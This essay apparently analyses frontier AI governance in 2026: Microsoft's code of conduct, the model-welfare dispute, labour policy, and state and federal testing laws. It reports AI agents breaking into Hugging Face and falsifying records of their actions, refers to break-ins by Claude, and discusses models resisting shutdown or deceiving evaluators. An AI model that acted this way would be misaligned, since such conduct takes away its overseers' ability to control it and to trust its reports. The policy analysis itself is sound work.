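Microsoft says it will put human control ahead of making its models as capable as possible. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asked what kind of AI the world really wants. An article published the same day, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), quoted him as calling acceleration at all costs "a crazy suicide mission". A month later he pledged not to continue developing a system that could "run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025).

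On 14 September 2026 the company turned this priority into draft rules, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), and opened them to public consultation. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Under the draft, Microsoft's models would never resist correction or shutdown and would communicate in ways people can understand, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

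The draft would also count any breach of the code as a failure. A developer that rewards a model only for finishing tasks may also reward it for cheating. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face would have failed their test under Microsoft's rule, regardless of their scores.

Microsoft expects superintelligent AI to surpass people at most tasks in the next decade. It calls containing, controlling and aligning such AI "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced", according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026). If that forecast is right, it makes sense to put control first, because most other safeguards depend on people being able to stop the system. The forecast could also be a reason not to build superintelligence at all, and Suleyman responds to that argument by pledging to stop if control looks doubtful.

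Writing a rule down does not ensure that a model will follow it. Anthropic already trains Claude on a similar document, but this did not prevent Claude's break-ins. Microsoft's rules will be more useful if the company can show that its models follow them even when breaking them would help finish a task.

### Whether to treat models as persons

In January 2026, Anthropic published Claude's constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. Suleyman thinks part of the document makes AI more dangerous. In the constitution, Anthropic writes that it is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally, but considers the possibility serious enough to call for caution. Work on this question is called model welfare. In February, after retiring Claude Opus 3, Anthropic interviewed the model about its preferences. Its answers included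 a wish to keep sharing its "musings and reflections", so the company gave it a blog.

Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, argues that training a model to think it may be conscious, and may therefore deserve protection, will make it harder to control. The model could come to act as though it were entitled to freedom. People might manage it while it was weaker than they were, but he thinks controlling it might be impossible if it became more capable than all of humanity. The argument depends only on how the training affects the model's behaviour, not on whether the model is conscious.

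His most convincing criticism of the constitution itself is that Anthropic's reasoning is circular. The company trains Claude on a text that expresses uncertainty about Claude's moral status, so Claude's own expressions of that uncertainty are not evidence of an inner life. He also objects that the constitution encourages Claude to have human-like qualities, such as curiosity about its own existence, which lead it to present itself as having a self and a wellbeing to protect.

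Suleyman's last criticism is that consciousness probably requires a living body. On this view, conscious experience evolved to help organisms stay alive, and language models have no comparable drive. But he concedes that the science is not settled, which makes it hard to justify his flat statement that AIs are not conscious. Anthropic's uncertainty seems easier to defend on this point, even though Claude's own answers cannot support it.

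Suleyman illustrates the stakes with the Hugging Face break-in, in which roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and falsified records of what they had done. One was told to proceed only if it accepted what the agents called "permadeath". He asks readers to imagine agents like these also believing that people were violating their rights. These agents ran on OpenAI's models, which were not trained using Anthropic's constitution. The break-in shows that AI can evade control without being trained on Anthropic's ideas about welfare, but it is weak evidence about whether those ideas would make matters worse.

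Anthropic has a partial answer in its constitution. When it published the document, the company explained that if aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. A model that followed this would accept shutdown even if it thought its interests mattered. Suleyman worries that a model might not follow it. A developer could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with the passages on moral status and one without, and comparing how they respond to correction and shutdown.

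Suleyman's opposition to giving models moral consideration began with concern for users. In August 2025 he argued that it would worsen delusions and dependence in vulnerable people, according to Jackson (2025), in *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious is ‘Dangerous’*. This worry is more ordinary and doesn't depend on superintelligence. Critics replied that studying AI consciousness could help society prepare even if it never arises, as AiNews' *Industry Reacts to Microsoft's Warning on Seemingly Conscious AI* reported. The two positions are partly compatible, since a company could fund that research without training its models to believe they may be conscious. But by December 2026 Suleyman was saying that Microsoft would not adopt welfare protections like those Anthropic was considering, and that he would oppose them for as long as he held his job, according to EconoTimes'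 *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

### Jobs and income

Amodei worries about jobs because he expects powerful AI. If AI can do most intellectual work far better than people, he expects very rapid growth, but also job losses that may be larger and last longer than those from earlier technologies. Economists usually worry that redistribution will slow growth, but Amodei thinks growth may come easily and the difficulty may be in sharing the gains.

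In the near term, Amodei wants to slow job losses and soften their effects. Wage insurance would pay people who have to take a lower-paid job the difference between their old and new salaries. Tax incentives would reward employers for avoiding layoffs, and the government would also pay for training and help match workers with employers. Amodei is willing to accept the loss of market efficiency these measures would cause because he expects the productivity gains from AI to offset much of the cost.

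If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would go further and give a significant part of the workforce long-term income support. This could be a universal basic income, funded by taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax.

Anthropic's economic framework ties its policy proposals to the unemployment rate, according to The Decoder. At around 5 percent, it calls for wage insurance, training subsidies, looser occupational licensing and an investment account for every child at birth. At around 10 percent, it adds broader unemployment insurance and help with basic needs. If unemployment exceeds historic highs, it proposes larger redistribution, including basic income and national funds that would hold a share of AI wealth.

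The unemployment rate could miss much of the damage AI does to workers. A lawyer who loses her job and finds work in a shop counts as employed, and someone who gives up looking for work doesn't count as unemployed. Amodei proposes that governments track AI's effect on jobs more closely, which would help, particularly if they recorded falls in pay as well as layoffs.

Hassabis asks what new economic models would let everyone thrive in a world of abundance, and says technologists should not answer alone. OpenAI's federal blueprint covers only severe risks and refers to a separate paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, for ideas on strengthening society's resilience. In his *Personal Superintelligence* letter, Zuckerberg rejected the goal of automating all valuable work and supporting people from the proceeds. He wants to give people AI that helps them pursue their own aims. That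 goal is attractive, but people who lose their wages would still need an income while they pursued those aims.

### Repression and the lead of democracies

Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears that a fully automated drone army would not. He also fears that AI could piece together the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available information, which existing civil liberties law did not anticipate. He makes four main proposals:

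- Autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, should answer to courts, legislatures and senior human commanders. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch.
- The government should not use fully autonomous weapons inside the country, including for law enforcement.
- Congress should stop agencies from buying people's data from private companies for mass surveillance, which current law allows.
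- Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

These proposals show that keeping AI under human control is not enough, because it also matters which humans are in control. A system that obeyed every order from its owner would be under human control and could still serve a dictator, so a code that only kept AI obedient would not address Amodei's fear. Microsoft's rule against resisting shutdown does not by itself create this problem, since a model could refuse an unlawful order and still let people switch it off.

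OpenAI's blueprint focuses more on the power of companies than on what governments might do with AI. It proposes letting elected governments set the rules and protecting employees who report dangers. Amodei agrees that companies need more internal checks than usual, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as one example.

Amodei's concern about geopolitics rests on the same expectation of powerful AI. A country with 100 million AI "geniuses" could set tens of millions to work on strategy, weapons and intelligence. He thinks a rival three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. If AI could also make repression permanent, it would matter a great deal whether democracies led. The argument is sound if a lead in AI converts into military power that quickly, which nobody has yet seen. It is also in tension with his other priorities, because trying to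 stay ahead makes it harder to slow down for safety, and his civil-liberties proposals are meant to restrain a democracy with that much power.

### What a focus on catastrophe leaves out

AI is more likely to harm most people through a scam, an unfair loan decision or the misuse of their data than through a biological weapon. Khan observes that OpenAI's blueprint leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud, job loss and harm to consumers, although these drive most AI regulation and impose continuing costs on companies that sell AI products. Khan calls the narrow focus "defensible", because catastrophes do the most damage, but also "convenient", because it shifts the burden from developers to government. Once AI safety becomes a matter of national security, the leading companies become the state's partners instead of businesses it regulates.

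The criticism is partly right. OpenAI's proposal would place a real burden on companies, which would have to evaluate their models, hire independent auditors, report serious incidents and protect their model weights. But CAISI would be largely responsible for inventing ways to measure the least understood dangers and for certifying people to measure them. Khan also thinks that OpenAI's focus on liability for "severe harms" would leave victims of lesser harms without recourse. OpenAI does call for preserving liability for severe harms, but it does not call for removing liability for lesser ones.

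OpenAI argues that a narrow law can address the worst risks without creating unnecessary barriers for startups and researchers. The blueprint would override only state laws on the same frontier risks, and states would keep their role in areas such as protecting young people. Under that wording, ordinary privacy and discrimination laws should survive. But Khan expects years of litigation over where frontier safety ends and consumer protection begins. OpenAI could reduce that risk by naming the laws it wants to leave in place.

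Amodei has another reason to keep the list short, at least where the government could block a model. He would limit that power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. If officials could also block a model for bias or offensive answers, they could more easily punish a company they disliked. This is a good argument against blocking releases over everyday harms, but it doesn't apply to fines, lawsuits or ordinary consumer law.

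Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks risks to national security and large-scale public safety, and the company handles other risks, including everyday harms, through its broader governance programme. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes some of that work, such as training for older adults affected by AI-enabled fraud and efforts to make models more reliable in under-represented languages. Hassabis's proposed standards body would also encourage watermarks on AI-generated images, which could make some deception easier to spot. These measures show that a company can worry about catastrophe without ignoring smaller harms. But a company can cut a voluntary programme at any time, and a legal claim would help someone who lost their savings to a scam more than a training course would.

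## When to pass binding law, and at which level of government

Anthropic and OpenAI both want Congress to pass a binding law on frontier AI soon, while Meta sees much less need for one. They disagree partly about timing, because Congress may regulate the wrong things if it acts too early or have little effect if it waits too long, and partly about whether American states should legislate first and what should happen to state laws once Congress acts.

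### The case for waiting

In his June essay, Amodei explains why Anthropic did not push for strict rules in 2023 and 2024. He draws on a point associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs well. The problem is worse in AI because many of the people who understand a new model work for the company that built it. A regulator who knows less than the company may write rules that are expensive to follow and make nobody safer.

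The next premise is that early rules tend to target the wrong risks, as Anthropic found with its own safety policy, and that a statute is harder to correct than a company policy. For example, the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add such rules during the negotiations.

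The last premise is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is difficult. The dilemma supports waiting less than the other premises do, because it counts against late rules as much as early ones.

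Anthropic asked for transparency first, so that governments could learn about the dangers from what developers disclosed and then write a narrower law. This approach addresses the lack of information well, but it does little about dependence on widely used models, since publishing a safety plan does not make them any easier to withdraw.

### The case for acting now

The case for acting now is mostly that AI advances faster than legislatures do. Amodei argues that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and that in the same time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses. In California, 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047, an early frontier safety bill, in February 2024 and the state's first frontier safety law, SB 53, taking effect in January 2026. The length of the software tasks that models can complete has recently doubled every four months, and at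 that rate it grows about fifty-fold in 23 months.

Amodei's other premise is that the dangers have now appeared, with Mythos Preview as his main example. He worries that even the steps governments have begun to take are at least a year behind the technology. He also sees a political opportunity, because evidence of danger and public backlash against unregulated AI have made policymakers unusually willing to act.

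Congress can reduce the risk of writing a bad law by setting the main duties itself and letting an agency work out the technical details. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, takes this approach. It would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to issue minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, and require the official to review them every year. The bill is less flexible about which models it covers, because the official could raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as frontier but could not lower it. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

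### Whether Anthropic's change is consistent

Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025, and in June 2026 Amodei called for binding rules. This change is consistent with his earlier description of transparency as a first step, to be followed by targeted legislation once the risks became more definite. Mythos Preview is a reasonable example of the evidence he was waiting for.

Amodei's earlier patience is harder to reconcile with what he says about speed. He writes that people in his position "could see clearly where the exponential was going". If AI changes in months and legislation takes years, a government that waits for a danger to appear before it starts drafting will always be late, and this was as true in 2023 as in 2026.

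His reply is partly practical. Most policymakers and companies did not want to regulate AI then, and transparency and similar measures "felt like all that was possible". This explains much of what Anthropic campaigned for, but not his mixed feelings about SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's legislature did pass. On that bill, he relied on the other half of his argument, that the rules might be wrong.

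Amodei still argues for waiting on stricter measures. He thinks the most powerful AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and may then need tougher regulation than he now proposes, but he does not want to act before the evidence supports it. He would instead prepare for a faster response. Whether that is enough depends on how much authority the first law gives the government. If every later step needs a new act of Congress, the delay he complains about will happen again when AI is more dangerous.

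### Liability and market incentives

Zuckerberg argues that companies already have good reasons to make their models safe, which casts doubt on the need for new safety law, now or later. A developer whose model causes harm can be sued and can lose customers. Relying on these incentives has an advantage over regulation, because nobody has to predict the danger. A court looks at harm that has already happened, and the company, which knows most about its model, decides how to prevent harm.

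Nvidia's Huang also trusts competition to improve safety because he thinks widely available models strengthen defenders. But in December 2025 he told reporters that a federal rule would be wiser than separate regulation by each state, which he said would bring the industry to a halt.

There is some evidence that companies act on safety without being forced to. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale even though no law required it to and doing so cost it revenue. But that was one company's choice, and OpenAI had a model of similar ability less than three months later. Market pressure has done little to improve xAI's safety disclosures. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the safety framework xAI publishes under California law as bare-bones, although Musk often warns that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence.

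Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm it could never fully pay for. A developer worth $900 billion that caused $9 trillion of damage could pay for only a tenth of it, even if the courts took everything. Victims would also have to show that the developer's model caused the damage, which could be difficult if an attacker had used several models and ordinary software.

OpenAI wants to keep liability for severe harms but thinks it is not enough. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, makes the company's case for federal testing to prevent harm instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards. This seems right for the most severe dangers, though Zuckerberg's position is stronger for smaller and more common harms.

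### What the state laws require and who supported them

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government, and Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that a federal agency should license the most capable models. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after legislators adopted many of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

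California then passed SB 53, a narrower law focused on transparency, and New York and Illinois followed with similar measures. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. They differ in details such as the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

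| Measure | Main requirements | Developers' positions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (vetoed) | Safety plans, ability to shut models down, outside audits | Musk in favour; Anthropic cautiously positive after amendments; OpenAI, Google and Meta against |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Published safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI first sought alternative ways to comply, later praised it |
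| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | Anthropic and OpenAI in favour |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Similar duties, plus independent audits | Anthropic and OpenAI in favour |
| Great American AI Act, House draft, June 2026 | Similar duties, licensed auditors, three-year preemption | OpenAI in favour of many provisions |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Documentation, copyright policy, and risk assessment for the most capable models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed; xAI signed the safety chapter; Meta refused |

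OpenAI's position on state law has changed the most. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, the company asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had joined a federal testing agreement or signed the EU code. By July 2026, Lehane was praising all three state laws as the basis for a national standard. OpenAI still wanted to avoid many different sets of rules, but it had come to see matching state laws as a way to do that.

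The penalties are small for the largest developers. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. The laws will therefore probably work mainly by exposing what companies do, which depends on how much they reveal. As Bullock points out, California has no realistic way to make xAI write a more informative framework.

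### Europe's code of practice

The EU passed the AI Act before most of the evidence Amodei now cites existed, and left much of the detail for later. The Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers who follow the safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

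Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI accepted the safety chapter but objected to other parts, particularly on copyright. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show regulators in some other way that it does, so the refusals matter less than they might seem to. No leading Chinese developer was among the original signatories.

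The EU set general duties first and added detail later, so it did not have to choose between acting early and acting with good information. This approach also meant that companies had to plan around a law whose practical meaning was unclear for about a year, which was part of Meta's complaint.

### Reverse federalism

OpenAI calls its plan for the United States "reverse federalism". States would first pass closely matching laws, which together would create a national standard in practice. Congress would then adopt the common requirements as federal law, give CAISI a formal role in testing, and preempt state laws on the same frontier risks.

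Lehane wants states to agree on published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He argues that different rules in each state would confuse consumers and divert money from safety work, especially at start-ups. His point about start-ups is weak for existing laws, because few small companies train models above the computing threshold, and California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would matter more if states began to regulate smaller models.

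A better argument for federal law is that states lack the capacity to enforce complicated rules. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, uses Illinois's audits as an example. The law requires auditors to be competent and follow generally accepted standards, but it does not explicitly empower a state agency to define either. AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete to be lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licences of those who did poor work. It could also draw on classified information about weapons and cyberattacks.

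Bullock thinks building this expertise will take much longer than a few months, so the government should start before the need arises. This argument for acting now does not require legislators to know exactly which danger comes next. But it does assume that the Commerce Department would do the job well, and Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical about AI safety.

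States have passed laws while Congress has not. If Congress preempts them and then does nothing for several years, the rules of 2026 could remain in place while the technology advances. Congress has been wary of giving up state laws without getting something in return. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

OpenAI's plan also limits what states can contribute. Lehane warns states against adding requirements beyond the common core and wants them to experiment mainly outside frontier safety. That makes sense if the common core is already good enough, but Illinois improved on the earlier laws by adding audits, which a stricter version of Lehane's rule might have prevented.

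### The danger of a gap

Khan, who criticised the narrow scope of OpenAI's blueprint in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, also objects that preemption could remove state rules before the federal ones work. Congress can override state laws with one sentence of legislation, but CAISI needs years to develop tests for the most serious dangers and certify people to run them.

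The size of this gap depends on what Congress copies. Khan accepts that Congress could adopt SB 53's definitions and penalties in full, and that transparency rules are the easiest part of the blueprint to implement. If those rules applied from the day state laws ended, the public would lose little that it has now. The danger is greater if Congress removes them in return for a promise of better tests later.

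OpenAI anticipated part of the objection. Its blueprint, published about two weeks before Khan's commentary, says that Congress should preempt state laws "[w]ith this comprehensive federal framework in place" and that CAISI should take on new duties gradually, as it gains staff and funding. But "in place" could mean either that Congress has passed the law or that the system is working, which could happen years apart. Lehane's article, published a month after Khan's, says federal and state efforts should reinforce each other but doesn't say when the state laws should end.

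The simplest solution would be to make preemption conditional, so that state laws could remain in force until the federal government had issued its rules and licensed enough auditors. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, asked for a change like this in *What They're Saying*, a collection of comments published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. OpenAI would give up little if it means that the federal system should be working before preemption takes effect, although developers would have to follow both state and federal rules for a time.

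### Congress in 2026

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required safety frameworks, incident reports and regular checks by licensed auditors. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the bill would also have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. In return, the bill would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years.

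Lehane called the draft a productive step and said many of its provisions deserved support. Amodei's essay, published six days after the draft, does not mention it but calls for stronger measures, including blocking power. Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption was too broad.

He was concerned that courts would look at what a state law does in practice as well as how legislators describe it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let the state do. Courts might likewise strike down a state law on chatbots for children if companies could obey it only by changing how they trained their models. The draft would also have stopped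 states from passing new laws on AI development from 2027 to 2029, when Amodei and Altman expect some of the most important advances.

The sponsors revised the part of the draft on frontier models and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. They narrowed the preemption and based the duties on a company's size. A developer that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. One that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would also face assessments by specially licensed organisations. The bill included emergency powers to restrict a dangerous model.

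Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he noted that it still had flaws. Trahan's office published his comment in a collection of praise, which is not a fair sample of opinion. But his change of mind is meaningful because he had opposed the earlier version for a specific reason, which the sponsors had addressed.

One remaining problem is that the bill would protect licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, unless they committed wilful misconduct. This might persuade more organisations to do the work, since few could afford to insure against a catastrophe. But it would also remove one of the market incentives that Zuckerberg relies on. The main penalty for a careless assessment would then be losing the licence.

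Progress then slowed. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. On 16 September, Trahan and her fellow Democrat Don Beyer had led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately.

Senators were discussing a separate bill that would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block some unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had published no text by mid-September, and Cruz had cancelled a committee session planned before the August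 recess to focus on child safety.

These proposals will also lapse if they have not become law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress that follows the November elections.

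## Who should test new models and who may stop a release

Congress has not settled who should test frontier models before release, or who may stop a release if the tests go badly. For now the Trump administration runs a voluntary review, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis have each proposed a more permanent system. Anthropic wants a government agency to be able to block a dangerous model. OpenAI would make testing compulsory but let developers decide how to respond to the results. Hassabis would start with voluntary tests by an industry-funded body, whose approval could later become a condition of entering the US market.

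| Plan | Coverage | Testers | Dangers tested | Time allowed | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Models with advanced hacking abilities | Federal agencies, led by the NSA on hacking | Hacking | Up to 30 days, voluntary | No stated consequence |
| Anthropic | Large developers whose models exceed a computing threshold | The developer, then an independent evaluator | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, automated research | No fixed period | Fines, a block on releases, limits on models already in use |
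| OpenAI | The most capable models, threshold undefined | CAISI | Severe risks, and the safeguards against them | A deadline set by law | Recommendations and public disclosure |
| Hassabis | Models that reach set benchmark scores | A standards body, with federal agencies | Hacking, biological threats, deception, evasion of safeguards | Up to 30 days | Nothing binding at first, later exclusion from the US market |

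### The voluntary federal review

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* dates President Trump's order 2 June 2026, although Khan's commentary on OpenAI's blueprint dates it 1 June. Trump had dropped plans to sign an earlier version in May because he worried that it would weaken America's lead over China. That version gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and the final order cut this to 30, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

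The review begins when a developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this with the help of a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. If the model counts, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

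The order applies to models based only on their hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not be reviewed. Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training a model to do well on its questions, but it also makes the result hard to dispute.

The order creates no power to refuse a release. Just Security argued that Trump could not have imposed compulsory licensing without support from a statute, and that the courts would have stopped him if he had tried. Still, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that a compulsory scheme would need the classified test, because it lets the government tell when a model has become dangerous.

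Officials had 60 days to work out the details. On 3 August the White House said the resulting framework was complete but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day it went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies, Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Smaller AI labs were unhappy with this, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

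The framework was still secret on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. They also did not know whether a participating company could still share its models with foreign governments, which matters to Britain's AISI.

Some critics think the review is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary preapproval system on 26 June, after the government had restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Conner made the same case in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, arguing that a company that has watched the government shut off a rival's models will treat any request as an order. He also worries that secret rules would allow favouritism. For example,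 officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

This criticism fairly describes what happened in June, but it is harder to say whether it describes the review since August. Both interventions came before the framework was complete, and the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 under export control law, which the order did not change. Publishing the framework would answer much of the criticism, and the government could do so without revealing the classified test.

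### Anthropic's plan

Amodei bases his plan on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out how this might work for AI. It would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so the financial condition does more to limit who has to comply.

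A developer would first test its own models for the four dangers that Anthropic wants the law to cover. It would publish the results when it released a significantly more capable model, and it would publish a broader risk report at least every six months. It would also have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer about the level of risk.

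A government agency would read all this and could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer had not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models until it had fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

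Anthropic also offers ways to limit the agency. One would require it to sue for these remedies instead of imposing them, with temporary measures available in an emergency. Another would let it act only on a finding from the developer or the evaluator, not on its own assessment of the risk. These limits make sense after a summer in which Anthropic lost its best models overnight to an order it considered arbitrary.

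With both limits, though, the plan would be weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. The FAA makes its own finding and can ground an aircraft without going to court first, while the agency Anthropic proposes would have to rely on somebody else's finding and persuade a judge. The framework also sets no fixed period for review before a release. Anthropic presents the enforcement section as a range of options and says legislators could start with a lighter version, so a law based on it could be much stricter or much milder than Amodei's essay implies.

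### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes but not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Small updates to a model would not need a new evaluation.

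CAISI would have to finish by a legal deadline, though OpenAI doesn't propose a number of days. If CAISI was late because it lacked people or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Federal agencies would also stop using frontier models that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation. This would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate, but only a weak reason to accept CAISI's advice, since a model that did badly in the evaluation could still be eligible for federal use.

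OpenAI does not want a single gatekeeper for new models. Khan considers this aim legitimate but thinks the plan gives up the only firm way to block a release. She says the plan amounts to a well-funded government red team (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and a duty to disclose. She thinks disclosure and liability are workable for most risks but not for the worst ones, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack.

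Khan also criticizes the deadline for making the test weakest when CAISI is busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic release, which seems clearly better. It would still protect developers from an agency that never finishes testing, which is OpenAI's reasonable concern, and it would delay them by a few weeks at most if Congress kept the extension short.

### Hassabis's standards body

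Hassabis's proposal is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American stockbrokers fund and must obey. It writes rules, inspects firms and fines them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The idea of copying FINRA for AI did not originate with Hassabis. An article in Lawfare traces it to a proposal that the article's own author made in April 2026. Google adopted the same structure in June under the name "FARO".

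In Hassabis's version, the standards body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as frontier-class, regardless of where it came from or whether its weights were open. Developers would share these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security was involved. It would also look for signs of deception and check that people could read the models' reasoning.

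The body would update its tests often, perhaps every three months at first. It would initially develop them with the companies, then later write its own and keep those secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis does not say when this change would happen or who would decide whether the tests were good enough. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now leads the safety research group LawZero, objected mainly to these omissions. According to *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026), he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a precise plan for making it compulsory.

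It is sensible to wait for good tests before making them compulsory, since a test that measures the wrong thing could block safe models and let dangerous ones through. But developers who preferred the voluntary stage could always argue that the tests needed more work. A fixed date for an outside review of the tests would make that argument harder to sustain.

### Rivals as testers

Musk has suggested that rival developers test each other's models. Rivals already have the expertise and computing power that a new agency would need years to acquire, and they would have a strong incentive to find faults. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried something similar when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results.

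Those models were already on the market, so the findings could not delay a launch. A rival testing a model before release would have a reason to exaggerate any problems and would get an early look at a competitor's product. Friendly rivals might also go easy on each other. A tester can have mixed interests, as Amazon did when its report led to the Fable 5 order, because it develops its own models and has also invested heavily in Anthropic. Rivals could be useful as extra testers, but someone neutral would have to judge their findings.

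### A disputed finding five days before launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a closed model on a Friday. On the Sunday before, testers find that it can break into the control systems of many power stations without human help. The developer replies that the test conditions were unrealistic and that its safeguards would stop any customer from using the model this way.

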